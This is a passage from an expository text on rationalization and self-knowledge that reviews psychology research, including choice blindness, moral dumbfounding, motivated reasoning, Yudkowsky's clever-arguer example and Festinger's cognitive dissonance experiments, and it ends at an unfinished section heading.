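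In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (2025), Morris, Carlson and colleagues tested how accurately people can report what drives their choices. They asked Americans to choose 100 times between two rental homes that differed on nine features, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Each person then reported how much weight they had given each feature, and the researchers estimated the actual weights by fitting mathematical models to the choices. The average correlation between a person's reported and estimated weights was 0.80 in one study of homes and 0.86 in another. It was 0.57 when people chose between real films, knowing they would have to watch a trailer for one of them.

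Morris and colleagues also showed observers all the choices one person had made and paid them according to how accurately they estimated that person's weights. Their estimates had average correlations of about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, well below those of the people who had made the choices. People therefore met the standard of self-knowledge that Nisbett and Wilson had proposed, which was to do better than observers. The result also surprised specialists, as 147 decision scientists had predicted, on average, a correlation of only 0.44 for homes.

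People were less accurate at describing how they had combined the features, such as whether they had relied on only one. Between 35 and 47 per cent described their method correctly, compared with the 17 per cent expected by chance. The researchers had also told participants at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, which people seldom do when they choose a film at home.

A recent student thesis, Farber (2026), had a less favourable result. Of 471 people choosing between foods, only 12.9 per cent correctly identified the feature that had mattered most in their choices. But each person made only 27 choices between foods that varied on nine features, so Farber's estimate of which feature mattered most must often have been wrong, and some people counted as mistaken may have been right.

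Nisbett and Wilson can accept much of this. People who attend to kitchen quality while choosing a flat know privately that they did, and may infer that it affected their choice. Morris and colleagues show that this private knowledge helps people a lot in identifying the causes of their choices when those causes are features they are deliberately weighing up. They did not test influences such as an item's position on a table, which nobody regards as a reason for choosing it.

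### The patient with the shovel

Gazzaniga's patients, who had split-brain surgery for severe epilepsy, show what can happen when part of the mind cannot get the information at all. In most people, the left hemisphere of the brain produces speech, controls the right hand and processes what is seen to the right of where the eyes are fixed. The right hemisphere controls the left hand and processes what is seen to the left.

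In the late 1970s Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux tested a teenager known as P.S. They showed a chicken claw to his left hemisphere and a snow scene to his right, and asked him to point to matching pictures. His right hand chose a chicken and his left hand a shovel. When they asked why, he said that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. His left hemisphere could see that he had picked a shovel but had not seen the snow, yet he gave a reason instead of saying he didn't know. Gazzaniga concluded that the left hemisphere contains an "interpreter", a system that constantly makes up explanations for what the person does.

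The split-brain evidence comes from very few people, most of whom had suffered from epilepsy for years and so may have had unusually organized brains. P.S. was also unusual in having some language in his right hemisphere. Gazzaniga's most famous examples are single exchanges, which show that such answers occur but not how often. A researcher who asks "why?" is also pressing for an answer. In 2017, Yair Pinto and colleagues reported that two split-brain patients could say whether an object had appeared anywhere in view, and where, so the hemispheres may be less isolated than the classic account assumes.

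That finding weakens the idea of two separate minds more than it weakens the story about the shed, which only requires that the part of P.S. that was talking did not know about the snow. His case is harder to apply to Ellen, because her hemispheres are connected. It shows that a person can fill a gap in his knowledge with a guess and not notice that it is a guess, but it doesn't show that healthy people have such gaps.

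### Defending a choice one never made

In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and two colleagues created a similar mismatch in healthy people. They showed participants pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons. In three of the 15 trials, he used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead. Participants pointed out the switch at the time in only 13 per cent of these trials. In the rest, they generally explained why they had preferred the face in front of them, and some mentioned features missing from the face they had chosen, such as earrings. The researchers called this choice blindness.

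Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, then tested opinions that people might be expected to hold more firmly. Participants filled in a paper survey on moral principles and current controversies, which was rigged so that two of the statements later read as the opposite of what the person had rated. When asked to explain their answers, 69 per cent missed at least one of the two reversals, and many argued coherently for the view they had just rejected. During a Swedish election campaign, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, altered voters' answers so that they appeared to support the opposing political camp. The voters noticed no more than 22 per cent of the alterations.

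Researchers elsewhere have only partly reproduced the political results. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017) ran a version in Argentina, reported in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*. Unlike the Swedish team, they found no change in how people intended to vote. Participants were also less confident about altered answers than unaltered ones, even when they had not reported an alteration. In *Depolarizing American voters*, participants corrected 12 per cent of the alterations in a first experiment on paper, but 41 per cent in a second, which differed in several ways, including a procedure that was less like a magic trick.

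One explanation offered there is that people know computers go wrong but have never seen a sheet of paper change its contents. A voter holding a form in her own handwriting will therefore conclude that the answers are her views, unless she is ready to believe that she made several large errors on a simple questionnaire. This is close to Bem's idea that people learn their opinions from their own behaviour, and it makes her mistake look quite reasonable.

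The most damaging objection is that many participants notice the switch and keep quiet. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) tested this by measuring participants' pupils, which widen when people are surprised. In the first of two experiments, 41 people chose between photographs, and the computer showed them the wrong picture on 8 of 30 trials. They mentioned the switch on 56 per cent of these trials. Afterwards the researchers explained the trick and asked them to pick out the switched pairs from a sheet. Participants identified 83 per cent of the switches they had not mentioned, and seldom picked a pair that had not been switched.

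People's pupils widened on switched trials whether or not they said anything. Most of those who stayed silent throughout thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, while others supposed they had pressed the wrong key. Of the ten people who never spoke up, eight said they had given reasons for a picture they hadn't chosen. If they knew this at the time, they were playing along with the experimenter, which is neither confabulation nor rationalization.

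The second experiment used faces, as the Lund group had done, and gave a less clear result. Its 23 participants spoke up on 60 per cent of switched trials but later identified only 29 per cent of the switches they hadn't mentioned. They may have missed the rest, or they may have noticed some and forgotten them, since unfamiliar faces are hard to remember. Their pupils widened even on the switched trials they neither mentioned nor remembered. Grassi and colleagues take this as a sign of surprise, but other researchers have interpreted similar results as extra mental effort without awareness.

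Memory tests also have a weakness, because someone who has just learned about the trick can work out which pictures he wouldn't have chosen and then believe that he noticed at the time. Participants in Tübingen saw a computer make mistakes, whereas those in Lund watched a person hand them a card. Grassi and colleagues accept that people's reasons for staying silent probably differ between the two, but they expect some people to notice and say nothing in both.

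The effect is at least much smaller than the 13 per cent figure suggested, and it shrinks when people care about the answer. Grassi and colleagues cite a study in which children choosing between familiar chocolate brands caught about 85 per cent of the switches, and another in which adults spotted almost every false answer about their own misconduct, such as cheating in an exam. This matters for rationalization because people usually rationalize things they care about. If someone altered Dana's answer to say she had returned the $20, she would probably notice.

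### Holding on to a judgement without a reason

In choice blindness, people easily find reasons for a position that isn't theirs. The American psychologist Jonathan Haidt described the opposite case, which he called moral dumbfounding, where people keep a judgement after running out of reasons for it. In his best-known story, a brother and sister named Mark and Julie decide to have sex once while travelling in Europe. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy it, never tell anyone and feel closer afterwards.

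In 2000 Haidt and two colleagues put this story and others to about 30 students, and an experimenter challenged their reasons. If a student mentioned birth defects, the experimenter would point out that Julie and Mark had used contraception. If she then said that it would damage the relationship, the experimenter would remind her that it hadn't. Stanley et al. (2019) report that 20 per cent of the students said at the start that what Julie and Mark did was OK, and only 32 per cent said so at the end. Some of the rest could only say that they knew it was wrong.

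Haidt took this as evidence that a flash of disgust produces the judgement and that reasoning defends it afterwards. Schwitzgebel and Ellis note that the findings are disputed, but think they can naturally be interpreted as rationalization. Disgust is poor evidence that an act is immoral, and on Haidt's account it also influences which arguments people look for. The students therefore differ from the passers-by in the shop, who had no interest in defending the pair on the right.

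Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, asked whether participants believed the story. If a student doubts that siblings can have sex without harming their relationship, harm may be her real reason for condemning them, and telling her that no harm came does not refute it. They found that many participants did not believe the assurances that the act was harmless. Others thought the act was wrong in itself, which is also a reason. Only 14 of the 53 participants had neither kind of reason available. Three of the 14 still condemned the siblings, and just one of them held to the judgement in the stubborn, puzzled way that Haidt had described.

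Stanley and colleagues offer a related explanation. People may accept that no harm came to Julie and Mark but still think they took a terrible risk, as one might condemn a drunk driver who got home safely. In their studies, people judged such acts more wrong if they thought harm had been likely, and drawing attention to what might have happened made their judgements harsher. A student who thinks this could easily be unable to put it into words while an experimenter keeps repeating that everything turned out well.

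Defenders of dumbfounding reply that agreeing with a reason on a questionnaire doesn't show that the judgement depended on it. Someone may tick "it could cause harm" but not object to other risky acts. Researchers who counted only reasons that people came up with themselves and applied consistently found more dumbfounding than Royzman and colleagues did. The defenders' point is fair and fits Nisbett and Wilson's argument, since people easily accept a plausible reason on a list as their own. But people also apply sincerely held reasons inconsistently, so the stricter count probably includes some who were not dumbfounded.

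Haidt and Fredrik Bjorklund wrote in 2008 that giving people a second task left them dumbfounded more often but did not change their judgements. The lecture notes *Moral Dumbfounding* cite a 2023 study by McHugh and colleagues as further support. If reasoning produced the judgements, one would expect distraction to affect the judgements as well as people's ability to explain them. But a person may have made up her mind about incest long ago, for reasons she finds hard to recall while doing something else.

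### False reasons with nothing to protect

Nisbett and Wilson mostly chose situations in which participants had little reason to protect their self-esteem, such as judging which pair of stockings was best or whether a description of a crib made a story sadder. Participants still gave confident, mistaken explanations. These are confabulations, but most are not rationalizations, because no distorting factor was involved.

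Even people who have something to protect may misjudge the causes of their behaviour without being motivated to. Bibb Latané and John Darley found in the 1960s that people are less likely to help someone in distress when other witnesses are present, yet their participants insisted that the others had made no difference. Shame at leaving a stranger in trouble could explain this denial, but people who had not taken part gave the same answer when Latané and Darley described the experiments to them. Most of these people had nothing to be ashamed of. The false belief was widely shared, so a bystander could have picked it up without any need to protect herself.

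The bystander may still have had that need, since guilt would give her a reason to accept the common view without questioning it. To find out whether guilt plays a part, researchers would have to change what is at stake and see whether the explanation changes too. If Ellen simply has a mistaken theory about trains, she should blame them as often for missing a dull meeting as for missing her sister's party. If she blames them mainly when she envies the host, envy is probably shaping her explanation.

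## How a one-sided case gets built

Even if envy is shaping Ellen's explanation, she can't believe whatever she likes. She can blame the Sunday trains because they really are bad. Without a plausible excuse, she might have to admit that she didn't want to go.

Motivated reasoning is reasoning in which the wish to reach a certain conclusion biases how someone searches for evidence or weighs it. The social psychologist Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, argued that people who want a conclusion still try to find a justification that would convince a neutral observer, and accept the conclusion only if they succeed. They search their memories for helpful facts and rules, and sometimes combine them into a new theory. A student who hopes for a good degree may remember the exams she passed and then work out why someone with her temperament is suited to study. She feels objective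 because each step is reasonable. She doesn't notice that she has used only part of what she knows, or that she could have made the opposite case if she had wanted to.

People may fail to reach the conclusion they want if they have too little information to build a case for it. In one experiment, participants watched a taped discussion among three strangers and liked the one they expected to date better than the other two. Allen Omoto and Eugene Borgida later ran a similar experiment but told men little more about a woman than which foods and colours she preferred. White men who expected to date a white woman liked her no better than men who expected only a brief meeting. Kunda thought the men knew too little about her to build a case for liking her. This is a guess about why the effect didn't appear, but it fits many other results in which people moved towards the view they wanted but stopped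 well short of it.

### What a one-sided search does to the odds

Every reason in a one-sided case can be true and the conclusion can still be badly wrong. *The Bottom Line* (Yudkowsky, 2007), an essay on arguing backwards from a conclusion, mentions a driver whose car makes a metallic squeal when he brakes and who doesn't want to pay for a repair. Suppose he could consider ten things. Five suggest that the brakes are sound, such as the car having passed its inspection in the spring, and five suggest that they are worn. He starts with even odds, and each consideration shifts the odds by a factor of two.

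Suppose a driver starts at even odds that his brakes are sound and has ten pieces of evidence, five favourable and five unfavourable, each of which changes the odds by a factor of two. If he looks at all ten, the favourable five multiply the odds by 32 (2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2) and the unfavourable five divide them by 32, so he is back at even odds. If he looks only for reasons to stay away from the garage, he finds the favourable five and reaches odds of 32 to 1 that the brakes are sound, a probability of 97 per cent. He has judged each of the five correctly, so a friend who checked them one at a time would find nothing wrong.

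His case can end up one-sided even if he considers all ten points. If he lets each favourable point multiply the odds by 2.2 and each unfavourable one divide them by only 1.8, he ends up at about 2.7 to 1. Schwitzgebel and Ellis argue more generally that someone with a slight bias on each of many questions can end up far from where an unbiased person would. These calculations assume that the points are independent. If three of the favourable ones come from the same mechanic, together they are worth less than 8 to 1.

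The driver's sister knows that he hates garage bills and would have come up with five good excuses for any car. To her, the excuses are equally likely whether the brakes are worn or sound, so hearing them should leave her at even odds. But if owners of squealing cars can usually think of five excuses and he can think of only two, she should start to worry about the brakes.

In Yudkowsky's main example, two sealed boxes are up for auction, and one contains a diamond. The owners bid for the services of a "clever arguer", who will tell buyers that the winning bidder's box has the diamond. The arguer writes this conclusion at the bottom of a sheet of paper, then fills the space above with signs in its favour and leaves out the rest. His conclusion depended only on who paid him more, so nothing he adds above it can make it more likely to be true. A curious person would list all the signs first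 and then write down a probability that depended on them.

In a companion essay, *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (2007), Yudkowsky asks what a listener should conclude from true statements that someone has selected. In his example, a coin is equally likely to be one that lands heads two-thirds of the time or one that lands heads one-third of the time. Someone tosses it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth tosses were heads. Yudkowsky says the probability that the coin favours heads could be almost anything, depending on how the speaker chose which tosses to mention.

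Suppose a coin lands on one side two-thirds of the time, and that side is equally likely to be heads or tails. Someone tosses it ten times and reports that three particular tosses were heads. How much this tells you depends on how he chose which tosses to report. If he picked the three before seeing how they fell, each head doubles the odds, so the odds are 8 to 1 that the coin favours heads. If he reported every head there was, the other seven tosses were tails, and the odds are 16 to 1 that the coin favours tails. If he wants people to think it favours heads and would have reported any three heads he could find, the odds that it does are only about 1.4 to 1, because even a coin that favours tails gives at least three heads in ten tosses about 70 per cent of the time.

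In a comment under the essay, Yudkowsky says that belief should rise a little with each good point a clever arguer makes, because he might have had no more points to make, and drop sharply when he says "Therefore", because he has no more to offer. Yudkowsky also warns against using this idea to dismiss any argument one dislikes. Someone who already knows the arguments for her own side learns something new from an opponent's true statement, however selective the opponent has been. The driver, for example, should still count the squeal as evidence even though the garage pointed it out.

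Someone who rationalizes is the audience for their own argument. The driver's sister can take into account how he chose his reasons, but he can't, because he doesn't know that he chose them.

### Where the slant gets in

The question a person starts with can bias their search for evidence. In 1991 the psychologist Thomas Gilovich suggested that people ask whether they can believe a claim they welcome, but whether they must believe one they don't. They can then accept the welcome claim because of a single point in its favour and reject the unwelcome one because of a single flaw.

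People can also choose what a question means. David Dunning and two colleagues found that people were more likely to rate themselves above average on vague traits, such as sensitivity, than on precise ones. The tendency shrank when the researchers defined the trait for them. A man who never forgets a birthday and a woman who cries at films can both conclude that they are unusually sensitive, because each defines sensitivity in a way that suits them.

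Wishes also affect what people remember. Rasyid Sanitioso, Kunda and a colleague led some students to believe that introversion was desirable and others that extraversion was. When asked for memories that showed how introverted or extraverted they were, the students who had learned to value introversion produced more introverted memories and produced them first. In a related experiment, students led to value introversion were also quicker to recall introverted behaviour and slower to recall extraverted behaviour. But natural extraverts still saw themselves as much more extraverted than natural introverts did, whichever trait they had learned to value.

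Other memory results are less clear. Students who had read that toothbrushing was unhealthy reported brushing less often in recent weeks than students who had read that it was healthy. They may have searched their memories selectively. But Kunda accepts that they may instead have changed their opinion of toothbrushing without noticing and then inferred their past behavior from their new opinion, an explanation close to Bem's theory of self-perception.

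Two people with the same facts can also apply different rules to them. In a common psychology problem, a witness says that the cab in a hit-and-run accident was green. Most people judge how likely this is from the witness's reliability and ignore how many of the town's cabs are green. Zvi Ginossar and Yaacov Trope asked some participants to answer as if they were the green company's lawyer. These participants did use the number of cabs, and gave a much lower probability when green cabs were rare. They may have looked for a rule that would help their client, or just thought harder than the others. Kunda points out that the experiment can't show which.

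When people stop looking for evidence also matters. In 1992, the psychologists Peter Ditto and David Lopez gave people a fake saliva test for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. They told some participants that the test strip would turn green if they had the deficiency, and others that it would turn green if they did not, according to *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions* in Decision Science News. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour. People who had been told that green meant good health watched it much longer before they accepted the result.

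In a second experiment, participants turned over cards with mostly unfavorable information about a student's intelligence and could stop once they reached a conclusion. Those who disliked the student stopped after a few cards, while those who liked the student kept going.

The driver shows how much a conclusion can depend on when someone stops thinking. Suppose his ten considerations occur to him one at a time in random order, and he stops as soon as the favourable ones are ahead, which happens in five out of six possible orders. If he stops at 2 to 1, for example, he has fairly weighed everything he has thought of so far, and 2 to 1 is the correct count. But a salesman who hoped to sell him new brakes could go through the same considerations in the same order and stop when the unfavourable ones were ahead. In two-thirds of the possible orders, each man would reach a point where he could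 stop with his own side ahead.

### Two studies of the death penalty

*Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (Lord, Ross and Lepper, 1979) reports the best-known experiment on how strictly people judge evidence. The researchers surveyed 151 Stanford students and chose 24 who firmly supported the death penalty and 24 who firmly opposed it. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deterred murder and the other that it did not. One study compared murder rates before and after a change in the law, while the other compared neighbouring states. The researchers varied which method went with which result, so that a preference for one method could not by itself explain the students' reactions.

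The students rated how well the researchers had done each study on a scale from −8 to 8. More than three decades later, *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (Guess and Coppock, 2020) reported a repeat of the experiment with 118 people online.

| Who was rating | Study finding deterrence | Study finding no deterrence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supporters, 1979 | 1.5 | −1.6 |
| Opponents, 1979 | −2.1 | −0.3 |
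| Supporters, repeat | 4.0 | 0.8 |
| Opponents, repeat | −0.6 | 2.3 |

In both experiments, each side thought the study that agreed with it was better. The 1979 students gave respectable reasons for their low ratings, such as a small sample or a failure to control for other differences between states. Kunda notes that the students at first accepted even unwelcome results. After reading only a short statement of a study's result, both supporters and opponents of the death penalty moved in the direction of the study, and opponents became slightly less opposed (by 0.4) when the result favoured it. They then read a detailed account that included criticisms of the method, which gave them reasons to reject the result, and ended up 0.9 more opposed than they had been at the start.

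Lord and colleagues' second and more famous claim was that mixed evidence seemed to have driven the two sides further apart. After reading both studies, supporters said they were 1.5 points more in favour of the death penalty, and opponents said they were 1.7 points more against.

This second claim has not held up well. Lord and colleagues asked students how much their opinions had changed, instead of measuring opinions before and after. They also gave everyone the same mixture of evidence, so they had no comparison group. Guess and Coppock reproduced the original results when they analysed their own data in the same way. But they had also randomly assigned other participants to read different combinations of studies, and found that people on both sides moved towards whatever evidence they had read.

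They found the same in a separate experiment on the minimum wage. Among people whose starting opinions were in the highest or lowest quarter, videos in favour of raising the wage increased their preferred wage by about 70 cents an hour, and videos against raising it lowered their preferred wage by about $1.50. In a smaller study, *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, Kuhn and Lao (1996) concluded that mixed evidence occasionally pushes people from a moderate position to an extreme one. So a person may find faults in an unwelcome study and still be a little persuaded by it.

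### Changing the criteria

People judging a job or college application have to decide how much each qualification counts, since no single flaw settles the matter. Gordon Hodson, John Dovidio and Samuel Gaertner used this kind of decision in a 2002 study of racial bias, which Schwitzgebel and Ellis discuss. Participants assessed college applicants, some with high entrance test scores and mediocre school grades, and others with excellent grades and mediocre scores. A photograph showed whether each applicant was Black or white.

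Participants who had scored high on a measure of prejudice that people usually deny having tended to rate the Black applicants lower. They then said how much each qualification should count in admissions. They tended to put test scores above grades if the Black applicant had low test scores, and grades above test scores if the Black applicant had mediocre grades. Less prejudiced participants did not switch in this way.

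A settled opinion about what colleges should look for can't explain why the criteria changed with the applicant. Schwitzgebel and Ellis suggest that many of the prejudiced participants were looking for a way to justify a low assessment they had already made. They may instead have worked backwards without any wish to defend themselves, reasoning that if they had marked down someone with poor grades, they must care about grades. Either way, the criteria they stated can't have been the whole reason for the low rating, and race isn't part of either explanation. Anyone who saw only one application might also find a participant's comments about grades sensible.

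### Is it reasonable to doubt unwelcome evidence?

In the 1970s, critics argued that psychologists could explain every supposed case of motivated reasoning without mentioning motives, because people with different beliefs will reasonably find different things plausible. For example, a sensible reader would doubt a claim that ice cream adds three years to life.

This is a strong objection to the death penalty experiment. Suppose someone is 80 per cent sure that the death penalty doesn't deter murder, and she reads a study that, as far as she knows, is as likely to be sound as flawed. If sound studies get the right answer nine times in ten and flawed ones get it half the time, she should think the study is 60 per cent likely to be sound when it finds no deterrence, but only 34 per cent likely when it finds deterrence. She would therefore be right to rate the same methods differently depending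 on the result, even if she didn't care about the answer.

Each study should still move her opinion of the death penalty towards its finding. The study she disbelieves should raise her estimate of the probability of deterrence from 20 to 37 per cent, and the one she trusts should lower it from 20 to about 10. If she reads both, the two effects cancel out and she is back at 20. In this simple model, prior beliefs can justify the unequal ratings but not a shift towards a more extreme position. The ratings are also the part of the 1979 result that later researchers have reproduced.

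Prior beliefs may give people reason to suspect a hidden flaw in a study with an unwelcome result, but they are a worse excuse for misjudging features in plain view. In 1989 Kunda and a colleague had heavy and light consumers of caffeine read a study that found either that caffeine sped up a serious disease or that it slowed it down. Everyone could tell the study's strong features from its weak ones, but those with reason to dislike the result rated the features as less sound, including the sample size.

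Kunda had earlier compared men and women who probably had the same beliefs about caffeine but different things at stake. They read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of it were less convinced than women who consumed little, but only when the article described the danger as serious. Among men, consumption made no difference.

An experiment by William Klein and Kunda provides stronger evidence because the researchers created the wish themselves. Participants expected to play a history quiz with a man who would be either their partner or their opponent. They first saw him answer a set of questions perfectly. Future partners rated him better at history than future opponents did. The opponents also rated the average student's ability more highly and thought luck played a bigger part in the quiz, which made his perfect score less impressive. They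 still judged him better than average, since they couldn't explain away everything they had seen. The researchers assigned the roles at random, so differences in prior belief can't account for the result.

The objection therefore succeeds against some experiments but not against motivated reasoning in general. Someone who reasons well from prior beliefs can also extend an earlier rationalization to a new case. Schwitzgebel and Ellis imagine that Dana, having talked herself into keeping the extra $19, later sees a man named Julio keep extra change at a café. She remembers that it was all right in her case, sees no relevant difference, and infers that it is all right in his. Her inference is good, but it rests on a belief she had no good reason to hold.

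### Does intelligence or expertise protect people?

One might expect clever people to be better at noticing a one-sided case. They may also be better at building one.

Psychologists have studied this mostly by measuring myside bias, the tendency to find, recall and accept more arguments for one's own side than for the other. David Perkins and two colleagues asked people to think of arguments about public issues. They reported in 1991 that people with higher IQs thought of more arguments for their own side, but not more for the other. In a 2013 review cited by Schwitzgebel and Ellis, Keith Stanovich, Richard West and Maggie Toplak found that the size of people's myside bias had little to do with their intelligence or other measures of cognitive ability.

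Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, went further and argued that ability can make the bias worse. He and three colleagues tested this on 1,111 Americans with a small table of numbers. One version showed results for a skin cream. Of the people who used it, 223 got better and 75 got worse. Of those who didn't, 107 got better and 21 got worse. On these figures the cream did more harm than good, because 75 per cent of the people who used it improved, compared with 84 per cent of those who didn't. At a glance it seems to work, because 223 is by far the largest number. Most people got the answer wrong, though those who were good with numbers did better.

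In another version, the same numbers described crime in cities that had or hadn't banned people from carrying concealed handguns. The researchers swapped the headings for some participants, so the table supported the ban for some and counted against it for others. The most numerate people now did well mainly when the correct answer suited their politics, and the gap between liberals and conservatives was widest among them. Kahan called this motivated numeracy. He thought that people who were good at arithmetic did the calculation only when the obvious answer was unwelcome. Kahan (2013), *Ideology, motivated reasoning, and cognitive reflection*, had tested a related idea about people who are inclined to stop and reflect.

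The usual defence, that people can reasonably doubt evidence that conflicts with their prior beliefs, applies less here because the question was which conclusion the figures in the table supported, and a person can work that out without believing them. But someone who doesn't do the sum may guess based on what he already thinks about guns. This would produce a political gap without any wish to protect a belief.

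Larger studies have not supported the claim that ability makes the bias worse. In a preregistered replication published in 2021, Emil Persson and four colleagues did not find that more numerate people were more biased. In 2023, Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large random sample of Americans. The original study had about 280 people for each version of the table. Only a few dozen of the most numerate remain in each group after dividing them by politics, so a handful of unusual answers could have created much of the pattern. The later studies deserve more weight, and they fit the review by Stanovich and his colleagues better. Numerate people are probably about as prone to this bias as everyone else.

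Kunda found good evidence that people think more carefully when they want above all to be accurate. But she suspected that when they also want a particular answer, they may put the extra effort into justifying it, so thinking harder might not help. She noted in 1990 that nobody had seriously tested this.

Trained researchers also build one-sided cases. In *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, the political scientists Taber and Lodge (2006) describe colleagues who accept results that confirm their hypotheses more or less at face value. When results go the other way, they look for flaws in the study and recode variables, and reconsider the hypothesis only if all this fails. Taber and Lodge leave open whether the habit is irrational, but think it lets weak hypotheses survive longer than they should.

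Practice at examining arguments doesn't seem to protect professional philosophers from rationalization. Schwitzgebel and Cushman gave moral dilemmas to philosophers and to two groups of non-philosophers, and varied the order of the cases. The dilemmas included whether it is worse to kill someone as a means of saving others than to let the death happen as a side effect. The order changed the philosophers' judgements as much as it changed other people's. When participants were then asked to endorse or reject general principles, the philosophers were at least as likely as the others to choose principles that fit the judgements they had just given. A philosopher could then have justified her verdict with a principle she had chosen partly because of the order of the questions.

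Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust also compared professors' moral opinions with their behaviour on a range of matters. The match was weak to moderate for ethicists, other philosophers and professors in other fields alike. It should have been closer for ethicists if they were especially good at finding arguments for what they already did, or if studying ethics made them live up to their opinions. Ethicists were more likely than the others to call eating meat wrong, but ate it about as often. This looks more like ordinary failure to live by one's principles than like rationalization, because people who wanted to excuse eating meat would be unlikely to decide it was wrong.

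Schwitzgebel and Ellis conclude that expertise in philosophy doesn't protect people from rationalizing, though they admit that the evidence is limited and comes mostly from Schwitzgebel's own work. As a case on the other side, they mention that some philosophers have come to agree with Peter Singer, who has argued since 1972 that people in comfortable circumstances ought to give most of their money to charity. Schwitzgebel and Ellis suspect that most of these philosophers would have preferred to find that they could go on buying phones and eating in restaurants.

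## How people come to believe the reasons they gave

A one-sided search explains how Dana found reasons to believe that keeping the extra $19 was fine, but not why she wanted them. She could have kept the money and admitted to herself that this was wrong. The social psychologist Leon Festinger offered an explanation in his 1957 book, *A Theory of Cognitive Dissonance*. He argued that people find it unpleasant to hold beliefs that clash with one another or with their own behaviour, and that they often resolve the clash by changing their minds. The idea became one of the most influential in psychology, though recent work has cast serious doubt on some of the evidence that made it famous.

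### The theory

Festinger used "cognition" for anything a person knows or believes about the world, herself or her own behaviour. Two cognitions are dissonant if, considering only those two, the opposite of one would follow from the other. "This money belongs to the seller" and "I am keeping it" are dissonant, because anyone who knew only the first would expect Dana to hand the money back. "I am keeping it" and "I take the bus to work" are unrelated.

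The amount of dissonance depends on how many of the relevant cognitions conflict with what the person has done, and on how much each one matters to her. It is the share of the total weight that lies on the conflicting side:

dissonance = conflicting weight / (conflicting weight + supporting weight)

Suppose Dana gives a weight of 4 to the fact that the money is the seller's and 6 to her belief that she is honest. Her only reason for keeping the money is that $19 is useful, which she gives a weight of 2. Her dissonance is 10/(10 + 2), or 0.83. If she then recalls the wet newspapers and decides that everybody keeps extra change, and gives each of these a weight of 3, her dissonance falls to 10/(10 + 8), or 0.56. The numbers are invented, and nobody can measure such weights in a real person, but the formula shows why finding more reasons helps her even if she can't refute the reasons against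 keeping the money.

She could also reduce the dissonance by giving the money back, deciding that $19 is too little to matter, or changing her opinion about keeping extra change. FORRT's *Cognitive Dissonance*, an open textbook chapter, gives the example of Paul, who eats meat although it conflicts with his values. He might convince himself that "ethical meat" does not really harm animals.

The theory does not predict which of these a person will choose. It also leaves unclear what it means for one belief to "follow" from another, since that depends on what else the person believes. A man who thinks shops always overcharge might see no conflict in keeping the money.

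### Conflict with one's view of oneself

Elliot Aronson, a former student of Festinger's, proposed in the 1960s that the important conflict is usually between what people have done and what they think of themselves. On his account, Dana is troubled because she thinks of herself as honest and has just done something dishonest. A habitual thief who kept the money would feel no dissonance.

In an experiment Aronson published with Judson Mills in 1959, some women had to read embarrassing material aloud to join a discussion group. The discussion was deliberately dull, but these women rated it more highly than women who had joined easily did. An Atlantic article excerpted in the Association for Psychological Science's *Members in the Media* describes their problem as "I'm smart, so how did I end up in this stupid group?" The women who had joined easily didn't have this problem, so they could see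 that the group was boring.

In the 1980s, Claude Steele proposed that people mainly want to see themselves as good and capable overall, and don't mind inconsistency as such. If so, Dana could leave the $19 unresolved as long as something else reminded her that she was a decent person. In 1983 Steele and Thomas Liu had students write an essay against their own opinion, and then let some of them express a value that was important to them. Those who did so didn't change their opinion to match the essay, even though the value was unrelated to the essay's topic.

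Aronson predicts that people with high self-esteem will rationalize more, because bad behaviour conflicts more sharply with their opinion of themselves. Steele predicts that they will rationalize less, because they have plenty of other things to feel good about. Some experiments support Aronson's prediction and others support Steele's.

Joel Cooper and Russell Fazio proposed a different amendment in 1984, arguing that people must feel responsible for a bad result they could have foreseen. Eddie Harmon-Jones and his colleagues disputed this in 1996 with experiments in which people wrote something they did not believe and then threw it away, so it could not mislead anyone. Their views still moved towards what they had written. But two of these experiments had 20 and 22 participants, too few to settle the question. *Vicarious Dissonance*, a recent preregistered meta-analysis (a study that pools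 the results of many others), describes the necessary conditions as still debated.

### One dollar or twenty

In *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance* (1959), Festinger and Carlsmith had male Stanford students spend an hour on two tedious tasks. The students filled and emptied a tray of spools with one hand, then gave a quarter turn to each of 48 pegs, over and over. The experimenter then said that his assistant had not turned up, and asked the student to tell the next participant, a young woman, that the tasks had been fun. He offered some students $1 for this and others $20, which would be more than $200 today. Later, in what looked like an unrelated interview, each student rated how enjoyable the tasks had really been on a scale from −5 to 5.

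Students who had not been asked to say anything rated the tasks −0.45 on average. Those paid $20 rated them −0.05, and those paid $1 rated them 1.35. The $1 group liked the tasks more than the $20 group did, which is the opposite of what we would expect if people came to like what they were paid to praise. In Festinger's account, $20 was a good enough reason to tell a small lie, so those students had little dissonance to reduce. He argued that the students paid $1 lacked a good enough reason, and found it easier to decide that the tasks hadn't been so bad.

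Bem's self-perception theory predicts the same result without assuming any discomfort, since an outsider would also guess that a man who praised a task for $1 meant it. Other critics objected to how dissonance researchers chose which participants' answers to count. Festinger and Carlsmith tested 71 students and left out 11, including some who suspected a trick and some who told the woman the truth. Excluding people who refuse the request tends to remove those with the firmest opinions, who are also the least likely to change them.

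Later researchers mostly varied how much choice people had instead of how much they were paid. They asked students to write an essay against their own opinion, for instance in favour of higher tuition fees. They told some students that they were free to refuse and simply told the others to write. Students who had been told to write had an excuse, much like the $20, so the researchers predicted that only those who felt free to refuse would change their minds. Psychologists call this method induced compliance.

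### Whether dissonance feels bad

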